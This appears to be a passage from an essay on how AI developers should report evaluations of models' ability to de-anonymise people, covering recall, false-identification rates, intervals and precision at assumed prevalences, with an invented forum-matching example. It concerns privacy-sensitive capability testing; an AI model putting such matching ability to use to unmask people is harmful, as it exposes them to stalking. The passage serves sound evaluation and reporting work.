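A report should also define each rate, because researchers can use one word in two senses even within a paper. Wen and Li first define recall as the share of interviews for which the right name appears among a system's candidates. When describing a graph, they then define it as the share of interviews that received a high-confidence label. By the second definition, a system that confidently named the wrong person every time would have 100% recall. The difference between the two recall figures is small for systems whose confident names are nearly always right, but it could be very large for a poorly calibrated system.

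A report should also state how many names the system could offer per query. In Wen and Li's test, DeepSeek-V4 Flash with web search proposed 2,087 candidates for 822 interviews, or about 2.5 per interview. At that rate, most names must be wrong even if the right person is always on the list, so precision per name is a very different measure from success per interview.

All the rates have to come from the same version of the model at the same threshold. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it combined the scores of several versions saved during training, as a precaution against underestimating the model. That makes sense for a biology test, where a higher score generally means more ability. In an identification test, the version with the highest recall may just be the one that names people most readily. If a developer combined its recall with the false-identification rate of a version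 that names people less readily, the reported rates would not describe any actual version of the model.

An interval is most important when the measured rate is zero. Anthropic gives intervals for most of its refusal rates, but reports only "0%" for the share of benign requests that Fable 5.1 refused without a system prompt. A true refusal rate of one in 10,000 would matter little, but the same false-identification rate in an identification system, at a prevalence of 0.01%, would mean at least one wrong name for every right one.

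### One result, worded twice

Suppose a developer's evaluators have tested a model and want to publish the result. A weak statement might be:

> The model identified anonymous forum users with 95% precision.

An adequate statement of the same invented result could look like this:

> The evaluators tested a version of the model without safety training on 7,000 long-standing users of one forum. They split each user's posts by date and asked the model to match the earlier posts to one of 200,000 later posting histories from the same forum. The right history was in the pool for 1,000 users and missing for the other 6,000.
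>
> The evaluators had fixed the confidence threshold beforehand, using other people. The model matched 420 of the 1,000 users correctly, a recall of 42% (95% interval 39% to 45%), and matched 20 to the wrong person, or 2% (1.2% to 3.1%). It also proposed a match for 12 of the 6,000 users whose history was missing, a false-identification rate of 0.2% (0.10% to 0.35%).
>
> At these rates, 100,000 searches would produce:

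| Share of users with a match | Right matches | Wrong matches | Precision (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 2,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 4,200 | 380 | 92% (89% to 93%) |
| 1% | 420 | 220 | 66% (53% to 77%) |
| 0.1% | 42 | 200 | 17% (11% to 29%) |

> The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the false-identification rate. People who deliberately keep two accounts separate are probably harder to match, so recall may be lower for them. The evaluators did not test larger pools or web search. The released version of the model refused 6,300 of the same 7,000 requests.

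The report should first change the verb "identified" to "linked". The model linked two parts of a posting history and never produced anybody's real name, so "identified" makes the task sound harder than it was.

The 95% in the weak statement covers only the 440 matches the model proposed for users who had a match. It leaves out the 12 false identifications of users who had no match. Including them gives 420 correct out of 452, or 93%, but that figure applies only when one user in seven has a match, a proportion the evaluators chose. The table replaces both figures with a separate figure for each prevalence.

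An adequate statement should include recall as well as precision. A system that names only 20 people out of 1,000 and gets 19 right has 95% precision, but it is a much smaller threat to the people in the test than a system with the same precision and higher recall.

With only 12 false identifications, the true rate could be anywhere from half to almost twice the measured rate. This interval makes little difference in the 10% row, but in the 0.1% row, correct matches could range from one in nine to more than one in four.

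The description of the pool lets readers judge how difficult the test was. All 200,000 histories came from the same forum, so many of the wrong candidates shared the user's interests. If the evaluators had filled the pool with profiles from unrelated sites, the model could have rejected most of them easily, but a pool of 200,000 would have sounded just as demanding. Readers also need to know that every user had posted for a long time, because a user with ten comments gives the model far less to compare.

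The sentence about refusals prevents a different misreading. If the evaluators had tested only the released version, and it refused requests at random, recall would have been about 4%. Readers might have concluded that the model was bad at matching people, when it had usually refused to try.

### When nobody measured false identifications

A developer can report a test honestly even if it had no unmatched queries. For the Hacker News agent, a statement might be:

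> The agent named 226 of the 338 people in this test correctly and 25 wrongly. All 338 had a public page that the agent could find, so the test did not measure how often it would wrongly name someone as the owner of an account when the real owner had no such page. If only one account in 100 had an owner with such a page, most of the names the agent gave would be wrong unless that rate was below about 0.6%.

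The last sentence gives a *break-even rate*, the false-identification rate at which half the names are right:

> break-even rate = π × (recall − wrong-person rate) / (1 − π)

For this agent it is 6.6% at a prevalence of 10% and 0.06% at 0.1%. The calculation uses only what the test measured. An agent that named somebody for three quarters of the people in the test seems unlikely to name somebody for fewer than one in 150 of those it couldn't find, but the statement leaves that judgement to readers and doesn't invent a rate.

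If the developer also reports the 90% precision, it should add "among people who all had a match" in the same sentence. It should also say that precision would be lower in a population that includes people without a match, unless the agent never named any of them. The wrong-person rate cannot substitute for the missing figure.

Reporting "no false identifications" for this test would be technically true but badly misleading, since none could have occurred. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to its alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning applies more strongly to a test in which the failure was impossible.

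Tests without an answer key, such as those on Anthropic's real interviews, support even weaker conclusions. A report on such a test can give the number of interviews, the number of names proposed, and how many names passed or failed each check. It should call the names that passed "consistent with the public evidence" unless someone who knew the answers confirmed them.

### Objections

Many readers will want one number, and journalists will quote one regardless, so the developer should choose it carefully. Precision is a poor choice because it changes with prevalence. Face recognition researchers often quote the miss rate at a fixed false-identification rate. The equivalent for the invented model is a recall of 42% at a false-identification rate of 0.2%.

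Counts are probably easier to understand: "Of 1,000 users it could have found, the model matched 420 correctly and 20 to somebody else. Of 6,000 it could not have found, it matched 12 to strangers." That is short enough for a summary or a press release. The full statement isn't long for this kind of report either, since Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

A report should include projections even though nobody knows the real prevalence. Without them, readers are left to apply the precision from the test, which assumes that the real prevalence matches the test's and is usually a bad guess. Each row in the table gives the result for an assumed prevalence, so it holds whatever the real prevalence is, as long as the three rates stay the same outside the test.

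The more serious danger is that a developer will choose the prevalence that suits it. The invented model's precision is 92% in one row and 17% in another. Using the same four prevalences in every report would prevent this, and a developer worried about a particular use could add a row for it. Usage data would help less here than it did with OpenAI's harassment estimate, because a developer might learn from its logs how often users ask for a name, but not how many of the people they ask about have a match.

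Someone who wants to play down the risk could quote the 17% and call the capability weak. I expect this objection to matter most in practice, and fuller reporting does make the quotation possible. But fuller reporting also answers the objection by showing that the 17% comes from one threshold, which an attacker could raise. Suppose that at a stricter threshold the model matched 150 of the 1,000 users correctly and one wrongly, with no false identifications among the 6,000. The true false-identification rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.05%, so precision at a prevalence of 0.1% could be anywhere from 23% to 99%. A figure at the bottom of that range would reflect the size of the test as much as the quality of the system.

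The claim determines which end of the precision range matters. Someone who wants to rely on the names needs the lowest precision consistent with the data. A developer who wants to rule out a danger needs the highest, at the threshold that best suits an attacker. The developer also needs recall, because a stalker whose target is in the pool cares little about the other 99,999 searches. OpenAI describes its own capability tests as a lower bound because better prompting or further training could bring out more ability, and projected precision calls for the same caution.

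Finally, a report may help attackers if it includes prompts, search strategies or worked examples of the clues that gave people away. The minimum set includes none of these. Error rates, the size of the pool and how the evaluators recruited people would be of little use to somebody trying to unmask a particular writer.

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide, because an attacker could use it to tell which of the model's names to discard. A public report can explain how the evaluators chose the threshold without giving its value, and an outside evaluator can check what is withheld. Results by occupation involve a similar trade-off, because they show attackers who is easiest to identify but also warn the people most exposed. Results for broad categories are probably worth publishing, provided that no group is so small that a reader could work out who was in it.
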